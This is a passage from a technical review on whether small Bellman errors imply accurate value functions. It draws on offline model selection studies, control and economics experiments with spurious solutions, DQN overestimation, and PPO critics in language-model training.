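Geist and colleagues then varied the states at which they measured the error, from those the best policy visits to mostly the starting state. Maximizing value worked equally well in every case. Minimizing the Bellman error worked as well only when the states were those the best policy visits, and when they were very different, it barely improved on the initial policy. A policy can satisfy the equation at the starting state, where no single change of action would help, and still make bad choices later. It is usually impossible to choose the right states without already knowing the best policy.

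### Choosing among trained agents

Programmers often train many agents on the same recorded data and must choose one without running any of them. The Bellman error is an appealing criterion because it can be estimated from that data alone. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* that researchers gave up on it too early. They give three reasons why it failed in earlier work: poor estimates of the error, data that covered too few actions, and sets of candidates in which every value function had a large error.

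One way to avoid the variance that inflates the squared temporal-difference error is to train a separate network to predict the right-hand side of each candidate value function's Bellman equation, then compare the candidate with that prediction on held-out data.

The experiment used recorded play from four Atari video games, with 100 candidate critics per dataset. In the table, a score of 100 means a method picked the five best agents available, and 0 means it picked the five worst.

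| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman error, with a predicted right-hand side | 95 | 81 | 69 | 65 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 87 | 64 | 60 | 47 |
| Importance sampling, which reweights recorded rewards | 66 | 37 | 43 | 24 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98 | 41 | 53 | 34 |

Fitted Q-evaluation did well on the robots, but on three of the games it did worse than even the simple squared error. It ran on only one dataset per game, while the other figures are averages over three. It also tended to rank smaller networks above the larger ones that played better.

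These results are compatible with those of Fujimoto and colleagues. The Atari candidates all came from DQN, an algorithm that holds its targets fixed, so none had been trained to minimize the quantity used to rank them. The score also measured the agents' performance, not the accuracy of their value estimates. The new method takes almost a week per dataset on six high-end graphics processors.

Choosing a critic by its Bellman error also requires at least one candidate with a small error. In a small test problem, Zitovsky and colleagues looked only at critics with large Bellman errors. Among these, the critic with the smallest error had a return of 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953.

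Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem on Atari in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*. They estimated the Bellman error in a similar way, but with a million transitions per game instead of 12.5 million. Neither this estimate nor fitted Q-evaluation consistently beat choosing an agent at random. On Breakout, selecting by Bellman error tended to pick critics that had barely been trained, probably because their values were still small.

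A critic can have a lower Bellman error than a more accurate critic because its values are small. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 every 100 steps and γ = 0.99, so that the true values average 1. A critic that outputs zero everywhere has a Bellman error only on the rewarded steps, and its mean squared Bellman error is 0.01. A critic whose values are randomly too high or too low by 0.1 is much more accurate, but its mean squared Bellman error is about 0.02, twice as large.

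In two simpler control tasks with better data, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues got consistently good results by using fitted Q-evaluation to pick the ten most promising policies and then using the Bellman error to choose among them.

### Averaging instead of squaring

Another line of work keeps the Bellman equation but does not square the error. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test that controls the quality of the candidates. They made 15 versions of Hopper with different gravity and 15 with different amounts of random noise. They treated one version as the real environment and used the policy's values in each version as candidates. Every candidate was therefore the true value function of some environment, and the method had to find the one that matched the data.

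Their selection method multiplies each temporal-difference error by a candidate's output and averages the products. Random variation in the next state averages out, and the true value function scores zero apart from sampling error. This method was the most reliable they tested. Most methods did worse as a larger share of the data came from a policy very different from the one of interest.

Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply by the difference between two candidates instead. If one of the two is the true value function, the difference is the other's value error Δ, and the average is

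E[ Δ(s, a) × (Δ(s, a) − γ Δ(s′, a′)) ].

On data from the policy's long-run behavior, the average product of the value error and the Bellman error is at least 1 − γ times the mean squared value error. With γ = 0.99, this average is 100 × (100 − 99) = 100 for a critic that is 100 too high everywhere and about 1 for a critic that is randomly off by 1. It is therefore larger for the worse critic, while the squared Bellman error is not.

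The full method compares every pair of candidates and subtracts a penalty, in case none of them is exactly right. In three groups of tests on Hopper, the squared temporal-difference error led to the worst predictions of a policy's total reward. In the main group, the average prediction error was 6.75 with this measure and 1.78 with the new method. When the data covered the policy poorly, these averages rose to 12.02 and 5.26.

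The squared error also came last on a fourth benchmark, which uses four MuJoCo tasks and 60 candidate critics for each policy. Random transitions probably don't explain this result, because the simulator is deterministic. The other methods also selected inaccurate critics, which misjudged a policy's value by nearly 60 percent of the range between the best and worst policies, compared with 73 percent for the squared error.

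## Experiments in which a network must choose among exact solutions

When an equation has several exact solutions, as in linear-quadratic control and some growth models, a network trained on it gets no signal about which one is right. The solution it learns depends on its inductive bias, which comes from its design, initial weights and training method. You et al. trained a network on a linear-quadratic problem, and it learned a wrong solution. Economists who ran similar experiments on asset prices and economic growth mostly got the right one.

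### A linear-quadratic problem with infinitely many solutions

You and colleagues used their example with two state variables, in which every matrix is the identity. A quadratic solution has a coefficient of either 2.414 or −0.414 along each of two perpendicular axes, and only the true value function has 2.414 along both.

They trained an ordinary network with three layers of 128 units on 10,000 random states, with both variables between −2 and 2. The loss was the mean squared Bellman error, with no boundary condition. After 1,000 passes through the data, this error was below 0.0001. The network had learned the wrong solution, which has coefficient −0.414 on both axes, plus a constant that does not affect the policy. Its greedy policy moved the state away from the target, as does the policy from the exact version of that solution. At a corner of the training region, the true value is about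 19.3 above the value at the target, while the wrong solution puts it 3.3 below.

You et al. argue that a network is more likely to reach a wrong solution because there are so many of them. But this does not explain why their network learned the only solution with −0.414 on both axes, when infinitely many have 2.414 on one axis and −0.414 on the other. In an appendix, they suggest that it did so because this solution has the smallest eigenvalues and is therefore closest to the network's small initial weights.

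A calculation with one state variable supports the second explanation. Suppose the critic is V(x) = px², where p is the only adjustable number. As in the earlier example, its Bellman error is (1 + 2p − p²)x². The error is x² at p = 0, rises to 2x² at p = 1 and falls to zero at p = 2.414. Gradient descent with small steps cannot cross the maximum at p = 1. It goes to 2.414 from any start above 1 and to −0.414 from any start below 1, so a critic that starts near zero learns the wrong solution.

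The solution the full network reached also depended heavily on its initial weights. Two standard schemes for choosing them, LeCun normal and Kaiming normal, tended to lead to the same unstable solution. You and colleagues also tried weights distributed uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1. They conclude that value-based methods may be so sensitive to random seeds partly because several solutions exist.

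Fixing the value at some states is a common remedy, but the requirements can be too weak or too strong. Requiring V to be zero at the target does not exclude the wrong function, which is also zero there. Requiring the correct value on a circle around the target still allows the wrong function plus a constant, as described earlier. You and colleagues then add a second requirement, that V be zero on a smaller circle where the squared distance is 0.5. No solution meets both requirements, because V would have to rise by 2.41 between the two circles, and it can rise by at most 1.21 under the equation.

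### Excluding wrong solutions by design

Another remedy is to build a network that cannot represent the unstable solutions. You and colleagues use

V(x) = h(x)ᵀh(x) + ε‖x − x*‖²,

where x* is the target, ε is a small constant such as 0.001, and h is the output of a network that maps the target to zero. Whatever the weights, V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so they call the architecture positive-definite.

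They prove that, without discounting, any exact solution of this form gives a stable policy. Along the greedy path, V falls at the same rate as cost accumulates. The wrong solution −0.414x² can keep falling forever as the state goes to infinity, but a function that is never negative cannot fall without limit. The ε term also makes V large far from the target, so the state cannot go to infinity while V falls.

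They tested the design on two simulated nonlinear systems, a pole balanced on a cart (four state variables) and a drone hovering at a given point (six). With five random seeds each, the ordinary network and the positive-definite one both reached small Bellman errors relative to the running cost. The ordinary network's policies diverged and had higher costs, while the positive-definite network consistently stabilized both systems.

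This is weaker evidence of multiple solutions than the linear test because the exact solutions are unknown here. A small average error on the visited states does not prove that the ordinary network had found another exact solution, but the experiment shows that the error did not indicate whether the controller worked.

The final costs also compare the new design with a method that Michael Lutter and coworkers published in 2020.

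| Task | Positive-definite network | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.87 | 4.38 |
| Pole on a cart | 6.98 | 10.28 |
| Drone | 8.64 | 362.31 |

The earlier method changes the discount rate during training and uses a different specialized network. You et al. suspect that heavy discounting made training harder and that the earlier network did not guarantee a unique minimum at the target. The table alone does not separate these effects, so it does not show how much of the drone's improvement comes from positive-definiteness.

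The design suits tasks in which the system must be held at a particular state. A walking robot must instead repeat a cycle, and for such tasks You et al. suggest better initialization or direct optimization of the policy. A policy can also stabilize the system without being optimal. In the continuous-time version of Bertsekas's example, the true cost function is zero everywhere, which a positive-definite network cannot represent. The only exact quadratic solution it can represent is 2x², whose policy stabilizes the system but incurs unnecessary cost.

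### Networks that found the right path

Kahou, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2024), in *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance*, began with the price of an asset that pays a dividend y(t) in each period:

p(t) = y(t) + 0.9 p(t + 1).

The pricing equation is the Bellman equation of the endless path, with dividends as rewards. Its solutions are the true price plus an extra term, z × 0.9⁻ᵗ, which economists call a bubble. A price with a bubble can satisfy the equation forever because buyers always expect to sell at a higher price.

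In their stationary case, the dividend rises from 0.08 toward 0.1, so the true price rises from about 0.895 toward 1. They trained a network with about 50,000 parameters on periods 0 to 29, without imposing the transversality condition. The 30 equations contain 31 prices, so they do not determine the size of the bubble. They repeated the training from 100 sets of initial weights. Up to period 10, the median error was within numerical precision and the 90th percentile was well within 0.1 percent.

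The remaining errors behave like small bubbles. If the equation holds exactly, an error of 0.1 percent in period 10 must grow to about 0.8 percent by period 30. When dividends grow by 2 percent per period, the 90th percentile of the error is about 0.5 percent at period 10 and nearly 2 percent at period 30. Kahou and colleagues built a factor for exponential growth into the network for this case, but the network had to learn the growth rate.

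They then trained a network on the growth model with logarithmic utility and discrete time to learn the path of capital from a given starting stock. The loss measures violations of the Euler equation, which states that the planner cannot gain by moving a little consumption from one period to the next. Without the transversality condition, paths on which the planner saves too much also satisfy this equation. On those paths, consumption shrinks toward zero and capital approaches about 31, compared with about 1.95 on the optimal path.

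The networks again found the optimal path, with errors close to numerical precision over the early periods. Even beyond the training periods, the median error in capital stayed below 0.1 percent. Networks trained on nine points were nearly as accurate. But the learned paths drift slowly away from the steady state, so Kahou and colleagues warn against using them for long simulations.

A harder version has two steady states, and the starting stock determines which one is optimal. The networks usually found the right one without any information that there were two. They eventually made mistakes close to the boundary between the two regions of starting stocks, and Kahou and colleagues recommend traditional methods when those regions are hard to separate. Near the boundary, paths to both steady states can satisfy the Euler equation and the transversality condition. Choosing between them requires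 comparing the utility they yield, which the loss does not measure.

These results concern paths over time. On the endless path, the price in each period is also the value of that period, so the asset-pricing test involves a value function. But in the growth model, the networks learn how much capital the economy will have, not what that capital is worth.

### The kernel-regression theorem

A companion paper, *How Inductive Bias in Machine Learning Aligns with Optimality in Economic Dynamics* (Kahou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), replaces the network with kernel regression, whose choice among solutions is easier to analyze. It writes the solution's rate of change as a weighted sum of fixed curves, one centered on each training time. Many choices of weights can satisfy the equations at those times. The method selects the one with the smallest norm, a measure that grows with the solution's slopes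 and with how quickly those slopes change.

They prove that, as the number of random training times in a fixed interval grows, the learned solution satisfies the equations at almost every time, and its norm approaches the smallest that any exact solution can have. The theorem requires smooth equations and a limit on the starting values. It identifies the solution the method finds but does not show whether that solution is the economically correct one.

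For asset pricing, both papers argue that the true price has the smallest norm. Their argument is that the norm of a price with a bubble is at most the sum of the norms of the true price and the bubble, and this upper limit is lowest when there is no bubble. But a lower upper limit does not imply a smaller norm. In the companion paper's example, the true price falls from 4 toward 1, and a small rising bubble offsets part of the fall. Over 30 periods, the price with the lowest total squared slope contains a bubble that grows from about 0.028 to 0.57. Over 60 periods, the bubble at the end would be only about 0.03, and over an infinite horizon any bubble makes the total infinite.

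Kahou, Yu and colleagues nevertheless report recovering the price almost perfectly with both kernels and networks, so total squared slope only roughly describes these methods' bias toward certain solutions. In the model with two steady states, they report that kernel regression found the correct path from all 70 starting stocks. They leave open whether the same bias would lead to the right solution when a method learns a value function or policy over states.

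### Whether a preference for flat solutions explains both results

Training may favor the flattest exact solution in both groups of experiments, and that solution is the true value function in some problems but not in others. This is an inference from the two sets of results, since neither group tested it on the other's problem.

This fits the linear-quadratic experiment, where the network learned the solution with the smallest average squared slope. The slope of V is proportional to its coefficient, which has magnitude 0.41 for the wrong solution and 2.41 for the true one. Averaged over the training region, the squared slope is about 1.8 for the solution the network learned, 32 for the solutions that are right on one axis, and 62 for the true value function.

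In the same problem, a preference for flat functions would favor the right solution if the network learned the state's path over time instead of the value function. With one state variable and a start at x = 1, the path under the correct policy is e^(−1.414t), and its total squared slope is 0.71. The path under the wrong policy grows without limit. A method that prefers flat functions could therefore find the right path but the wrong value function.

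Kahou and colleagues found a similar reversal within the growth model. They trained networks to give a decision for each level of capital, using 16 levels and 100 sets of initial weights. Networks that output next period's capital avoided the over-saving solutions in every run, while networks that output consumption violated the transversality condition in every run, even though their Euler errors were, if anything, smaller.

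The two networks solve the same equations, so their results differ because of what they represent. Saving too much raises capital to about 16 times its optimal long-run level, which makes the wrong capital path much steeper than the right one. It only lowers consumption to zero, so the wrong consumption path is no steeper than the right one and ends lower. Kahou and colleagues recommend learning a quantity that explodes when the transversality condition fails, such as the worth of an extra unit of consumption.

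In the growth model with the tangent lines, that quantity need not explode. Under the line with A = 2, consumption stays at 0.25 and an extra unit of it is always worth 2, although the transversality condition fails. Preferring flatter solutions would also mislead in this model. Between k = 1 and k = 4, the integral of the squared slope is 3.63 for the line with A = 1.1 and 5.35 for the true curve. Every line with A below about 1.33 is flatter than the true curve on this range.

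Other kinds of simplicity lead to different choices. All the lines have less curvature than the true value function, but the true function has lower values overall. A network biased toward small slopes or little curvature might learn a line, while one biased toward small outputs might learn the true function. Neither group trained a network on these lines, so which solution one would learn is unknown.

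### A pursuit game in which flatness fails

*Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) provides a test whose result flatness does not explain. In its game, a pursuer chases a slightly slower evader around a loop of length 2. The gap closes at a rate of 0.2, and the evader is caught at a distance of 0.08. The value is the time until capture under optimal play, or the time remaining if that is shorter. The paper also uses two- and four-dimensional versions of the loop.

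The wrong solutions have kinks, like the zigzags in the corridor. For example, when the distance is 0.88 and five units of time remain, the true value is 4. A wrong solution can give this position a value of 0, as if it were a second place of capture, and violate the equation only at its kinks.

They trained four kinds of network ten times on each of the three spaces, for 120 runs in total. The results depended strongly on the design:

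- A standard network with periodic inputs, called Fourier features, learned a wrong solution in all 30 runs. Its errors in the equation were small.
- A network whose loss penalized mismatches at the point where the loop closes found the true function in one and two dimensions but was unreliable in four.
- A network that received the players' relative position and the shortest distance between them succeeded in all 30 runs.
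- A network that took the minimum over several routes around the loop succeeded in 27 of 30.

A preference for flat functions would have favored the true solution here. The equation makes V rise with the remaining time at a rate of 1 minus 0.2 times its slope in space, so a lower V must be steeper on average. Every wrong solution lies at or below the true value function and is therefore at least as steep on average. The networks with Fourier features still learned wrong solutions. The successful designs received the distance from which the true value is built, so their accuracy does not show what a network would do without it.

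Jimenez and colleagues also devised a test for wrong solutions that does not use the true values. It compares the network's output at a point with its outputs at equal distances on either side, which reveals valleys that the true function cannot have. The test detected the wrong solutions from the networks with Fourier features and the harmful failures of the minimum-based design. It applies to equations with a particular convex form. Smooth errors such as the tangent lines or −0.414x² have no such valleys, so a search for valleys would miss them.

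### Small errors as evidence of accuracy in economics

Maliar (2024), in discussion slides also titled *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance*, considered the asset-pricing and growth examples too simple to support broad conclusions. Maliar asked for tests on large macroeconomic models and doubted that the method would work for non-stationary ones. Many economic problems also have kinks or sudden changes, for instance when a borrower defaults, and a preference for small norms may not help in those cases.

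Maliar also asked whether anyone needs to check the transversality condition if the algorithm is stable, and when a network might violate it. The check is needed because a network can violate the condition even when training converges and the Euler errors are tiny, as every consumption network in the paper's appendix did. The linear-quadratic network also trained without trouble but produced an unstable policy, so stable training does not imply a stable policy.

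Economists increasingly train networks on equilibrium conditions because they do not have the true solution. Scheidegger's *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) teaches graduate students to turn such conditions, including the HJB equation, into losses. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) describes the standard method as driving the error to zero on the states the solver visits, with no other training signal.

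When no exact solution is known, Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, treat small errors in the Bellman equation and in the conditions for an optimal choice as reliable evidence of accuracy. They measure these errors on newly simulated states. For most of their problems, the errors are between 0.0001 and 0.001.

Testing a network at new states can detect poor generalization, but not a spurious solution that satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere. Adding an Euler test may not help. In the growth model with the tangent lines, the return on capital equals the discount rate, so any constant level of consumption satisfies the Euler equation. The line with A = 2 therefore passes both tests exactly.

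Besides using these errors, Peng and Guo compare their results with exact solutions where those exist. They stress that network training can stop at a poor solution. One comparison uses a discounted linear-quadratic problem with random shocks and aversion to risk. With eight state variables, the learned value was within 0.1 percent of the true one, and with 100 it was within 0.01 percent. These figures come from varying one state variable while holding the others fixed.

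Peng and Guo's success is consistent with the failure that You and colleagues found, because the training methods differ. Peng and Guo fit the value network to a target computed from earlier estimates, while You and colleagues minimize the Bellman error directly. The difference can matter even for a critic with one adjustable number. Suppose the next state is 2x + u, the cost is x² + u², there is no discounting, and V = px². Starting from p = 0, repeatedly computing a target and moving p to it gives 1, 3, 4 and 4.2, and converges to the true value of 4.236. Gradient descent on the squared Bellman error from the same start converges to the wrong solution, −0.236. Holding the target fixed does not always prevent this, since value iteration converges to the wrong solution in Bertsekas's example.

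Comparing the network with an independent solution gives stronger evidence than any of these errors. *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space* (2025) reports Euler equation errors and also compares the network's policy with one computed on a dense grid. The mean difference was below 0.005 percent. Grids become impractical in the large models for which economists most want to use networks, but solving a small version both ways can still show whether the method selects the right solution in that version.

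In some problems, a small error in satisfying the equation does limit the error in the value. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains* (2026) proves such bounds, under certain conditions, for problems with random shocks and a known value at a fixed final date. The pursuit game has a final date but no random shocks, and the infinite-horizon growth model has no final date.

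## Value estimates measured in trained agents

Researchers have compared predicted values with the rewards that followed in simulated robots, language models and programs that play video games. Most comparisons found large errors, although the complete Bellman equation has only one bounded solution in nearly all of these tasks.

### Overestimation in Atari games

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, measured DQN's value estimates on 49 Atari games. At regular intervals during training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest action value in each state it visited. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted rewards that followed each state. Accurate estimates would have matched this second average by the end of training, but DQN's were too high in all 49 games,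 by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so steeply that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as they rose.

The cause is the maximum in DQN's target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose that a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and that the estimates have independent errors drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest one is too high by an average of 9/11, or about 0.82, because it belongs to whichever action is most overestimated.

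The target then passes this error back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.82 raises the target by 0.81. If new random errors of the same size arise at every step, the bias builds up to 0.81/(1 − 0.99) = 81. The experiments limited rewards to between −1 and 1, so no true value could exceed 100.

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that estimation errors can cause overestimation even when they aren't independent. If the errors average to zero over m equally good actions and their mean square is C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. They also fit polynomials to true values at a few sampled states, and show that a polynomial flexible enough to pass through every sample can overestimate more than a simpler one, because it is less accurate between the samples. Random transitions can't explain the Atari results, because the games were deterministic.

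Double DQN reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with the current network but taking its value from an older copy. If the two networks make different errors, the older copy gives a lower value to an action that the current one overrates. This change brought the estimates much closer to the returns and raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 percent of a human tester's. Overestimation does not always hurt performance, since DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its values.

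*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN removes only part of the overestimation in learned values. The paper trains two action-value functions, each used to compute the other's targets, and this reduced overestimation further across 57 Atari games.

*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents trained with targets that use the value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the maximum over actions. In Asteroids and Asterix, the best agents' values closely matched the returns over whole episodes. Asterix is one of the two games in which DQN's estimates rose most steeply. The close match fits the explanation, but these agents also used different networks from DQN, and the best agents may not be typical. In a version of Tetris, the estimates were too high for short episodes and too low for long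 ones. A correct value function would show the same pattern, because it predicts the average over episodes of all lengths.

### Critics that fit their targets but not the returns

Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic had predicted and less likely if it turned out worse. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the critics of PPO and TRPO, an older method of the same family, on three MuJoCo robots. On state-action pairs the critics had not trained on, their predictions were close to the training targets but about 50 percent off the true returns.

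Such a gap is possible because the targets consist largely of the critic's own estimates. With the settings in these experiments, a reward l steps ahead is weighted by (0.99 × 0.95)ˡ in the target instead of 0.99ˡ, and the critic's estimates for later states make up the difference. If every step gives a reward of 1, the true value is 100. A critic that outputs 50 everywhere then has a target of about 58.4, of which 16.8 comes from recorded rewards and 41.6 from the critic itself. Its output is 14 percent below the target but 50 percent below the true value.

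On the training pairs, though, the error against the returns was also quite small. The critics had fitted the roughly 2,000 steps they received in each round without learning values that held at other states. Marchesini and Amato blame optimization in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023), since critics can get stuck at weights that small changes don't improve. Searching randomly perturbed copies of the critic for a better fit led to policies with higher returns.

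A poor critic can still be useful to policy gradient methods. Ilyas and colleagues found that agents trained without one received almost ten times less reward. The critic mainly provides a baseline that is subtracted from the return. Subtracting any function of the state leaves the average direction of the policy update unchanged, so a more accurate baseline only makes the update less noisy. DQN, by contrast, chooses actions by comparing the value estimates themselves, so errors in them can change which action it takes.

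### Why a text of limited length has one exact value function

Companies train language models with the same methods. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there is usually no discounting.

The Bellman equation could allow any value on an undiscounted loop, but a text can't loop because it only gets longer. Suppose the maximum length is L tokens. A text with L − 1 tokens must end with the next one, so its value is the average final reward over the possible next tokens. This fixes the values at length L − 1, which fix those at length L − 2, and so on back to the prompt. Exactly one function therefore satisfies the equation at every possible text. A spurious solution on the endless path requires an error that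 can keep growing, which is impossible here because the error must be zero at the end and therefore at every earlier step.

Only the end of a response provides information about the true values. Before that there are no rewards, so the Bellman equation only requires each value to equal the average of the next ones, which any constant satisfies. A critic that outputs 0.5 for every unfinished text has zero Bellman error except where the next token can end the response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that may be a single position.

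The average squared temporal-difference error doesn't distinguish the constant critic from the true value function either. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time. The constant critic predicts 0.5 at every step, so its only error is 0.5 at the end of each response, and its squared errors add up to 0.25. The true value function changes as the response unfolds, and the expected squares of these changes also add up to 0.25, the variance of the outcome.

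The data also cover almost none of the possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token openings. Most longer texts in training appear only once, so the critic has to generalize from similar texts.

### Checking critics by continuing the text

True values are easy to measure in language models because a researcher can have the model continue any partial response many times. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this to evaluate PPO critics on mathematics problems. They generated 256 continuations from each reasoning step and took the share of correct answers as the true value. The standard error of this share is at most about 0.03.

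In the largest test, which used a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value at most about 65 percent of the time, and less often early in training. It often gave high values to hopeless steps and low values to promising ones. Given five possible next steps, it picked the best only slightly more often than chance for most of the training. Its errors grew toward the end of a response, where the text varies more and so resembles the training data less.

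The critics scored well on the usual diagnostic, explained variance, which measures how much of the variation in returns a critic accounts for. Their scores were between 0.7 and 0.9, but a critic can score well by telling easy problems from hard ones.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that their critics for Qwen3 models distinguished successful responses from unsuccessful ones, but their values stayed nearly flat within a response, even though the success rate of the continuations often jumped from one step to the next. Sometimes the critic's value moved in the opposite direction from the success rate.

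These critics did not learn from their own estimates at all. Every token's target was the final reward R, so the Bellman equation played no part in training. For a response of T tokens with predictions v₁ to v_T and average v̄, Li and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)².

The last term penalizes any variation within the response. They also found that neighbouring texts, which differ by one token, produce nearly the same update to the network and so tend to pull its predictions together.

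Besides the penalty, flattening depends on having few examples of each partial text and a network that generalizes too broadly. If many responses passed through the same partial text and half succeeded, a prediction of 0.5 would minimize the loss there, whatever the critic predicted elsewhere. With enough data, the penalty alone would therefore not flatten the critic. In a maze game with known values, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew while the training settings stayed the same.

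Li and colleagues then applied the loss to only three widely separated positions in each response. This reduced the squared error in the critic's values, relative to each response's average, by 36 percent at the point 30 percent of the way through the response, by 11 percent at the 60 percent point and by 21 percent at the 90 percent point.

Several other projects address the same weakness. *TPPO* (2026) also reports that standard PPO critics fail to follow changes in value along a response. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that, at every model size tested, generative critics had much lower errors than the usual critics, which output a single number. For agents that carry out long tasks, *FOCUS* (2026) compares the critic with the average outcome of 16 continuations and finds that the critic's ranking of states improves steadily during training.

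### Untrained estimates and cut-off responses

When the targets include the critic's own estimates, a poorly initialized critic can ruin the policy before the critic has learned anything. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write long chains of reasoning. They initialized the critic from a reward model, a network that scores finished responses, as is common. The reward model gave lower scores to less complete texts, so the critic's values rose along each response. Every early token therefore seemed to improve the expected outcome, and by more than later tokens did. The model learned to write shorter responses and solved fewer problems.

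The targets also passed the reward back too slowly. With the standard setting of 0.95, only 0.6 percent of a reward at the end reaches the target 100 tokens earlier, and almost none reaches the target 1,000 tokens earlier. The rest of each target comes from the critic's own estimates, so early values can become correct only after later ones do.

Yuan and colleagues corrected both problems by training the critic on complete outcomes, starting before the policy began to change and continuing afterwards. The table gives the share of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, that the model solved in one attempt.

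| Training method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and complete outcomes as targets | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |

The scores are good evidence that the critic caused the collapse, but they don't measure how accurate its values became. Yuan and colleagues did not check those values against continuations. *VAPO* (2025) adopts both corrections. *Bringing Value Models Back* found that the corrected method's advantage faded during training, leaving it only marginally ahead of methods without a critic.

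*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that an untrained critic's average prediction started far off, at −5.5, and took about 20 training steps to reach the average return. After 200 steps, the critic could rank responses, but its values still could not be read as probabilities of success.

In the same work, 19 to 54 percent of responses, depending on the model, were cut off at the limit of 5,120 tokens. Only 8 to 14 percent of these were correct. Counting the rest as failures is right if the limit is part of the task, and the critic has access to the length of the text so far. But the values then apply only to that limit. A promising argument that is cut off has a low value, which a longer limit would change. Cut-off responses can also make a critic look more accurate than it is. When the evaluation left them out, the critic ranked responses to the same problem less accurately, because detecting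 a response that will be cut off is easier than detecting a wrong argument.

A program can instead treat the cut-off text as unfinished and use the critic's estimate at the cut in place of the missing ending. The data doesn't include the continuation, so nothing corrects that estimate. Without discounting, its error carries back in full to the estimate for the prompt.

Another difficulty with robots is that their state often doesn't include the time. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a walking robot one step before a time limit has a value of 1 if the limit ends the task, but 100 if the robot would keep walking indefinitely. A program that records every time limit as a real ending gives the critic conflicting targets for the same posture.

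### Whole-response errors and methods without a critic

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) trains a language model on the Bellman equation without a separate critic. It derives action values from the model's own outputs, adds up the signed Bellman errors along a response and squares the total. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. The method needs only the final reward. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies it to arithmetic with one response per prompt.

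Here the training condition has several exact solutions. Suppose that all action values at one partial text are 1 too low and all others are correct. The step into that text has a Bellman error of 1 and the step out of it has an error of −1, so the errors sum to zero on every response. Even unlimited data therefore does not determine the values at intermediate texts. This does not harm the policy, because lowering all the action values at a text by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged.

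Many current methods have no critic, so the question doesn't arise for them. GRPO, RLOO and DAPO generate several responses to each prompt and compare each response's reward with the group's average. If three of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.375, and in the simplest version every token of a correct response gets the same credit of 0.625. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse responses and doesn't estimate values either. *VinePPO* replaces the critic with the average reward of nine continuations from each reasoning step. These averages were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90 percent of the time, and models trained this way solved more problems than models trained with PPO.

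*Trust the Critic More* (2026) reports that methods with a critic are not widely used to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. For most models trained this way, then, the question of whether a function that satisfies the Bellman equation is the true value function does not arise.

### Errors that build up with the horizon

Agents that learn from recorded data usually need a critic, and many of their tasks take thousands of steps. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* found that, in the combination lock described earlier, critics with one-step and 64-step targets had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step critics had much larger value errors. These value errors grew with distance from the end of the episode.

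*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* derives how fast Bellman errors add up to a value error in a deterministic, undiscounted task with a known final value. If the Bellman errors have a typical size of 0.1 over 4,096 steps and their signs are random, the value error at the start is typically about 6.4, because random errors partly cancel and their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the errors all have the same sign, the value error is about 410. A network that shrinks all its values toward zero produces same-sign errors when every reward is negative. Discounting limits the build-up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

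Accumulation alone doesn't explain the measured errors. On clean data, the one-step critic's error grew by three orders of magnitude as the lock went from 512 to 4,096 states. If the individual Bellman errors had stayed the same size, a chain eight times as long could have made the value error at most eight times as large. The Bellman errors must therefore have grown more than a hundredfold. All critics received a million updates, so the most likely reason is that training on the longer chains stopped before information from the end had reached the start.

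In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, none of four standard methods solved all four simulated robot tasks, even with up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount of data. Enlarging the networks to as many as 591 million parameters was not enough either. Targets that span several steps raised success rates on many tasks, but this result does not show whether the values were more accurate.

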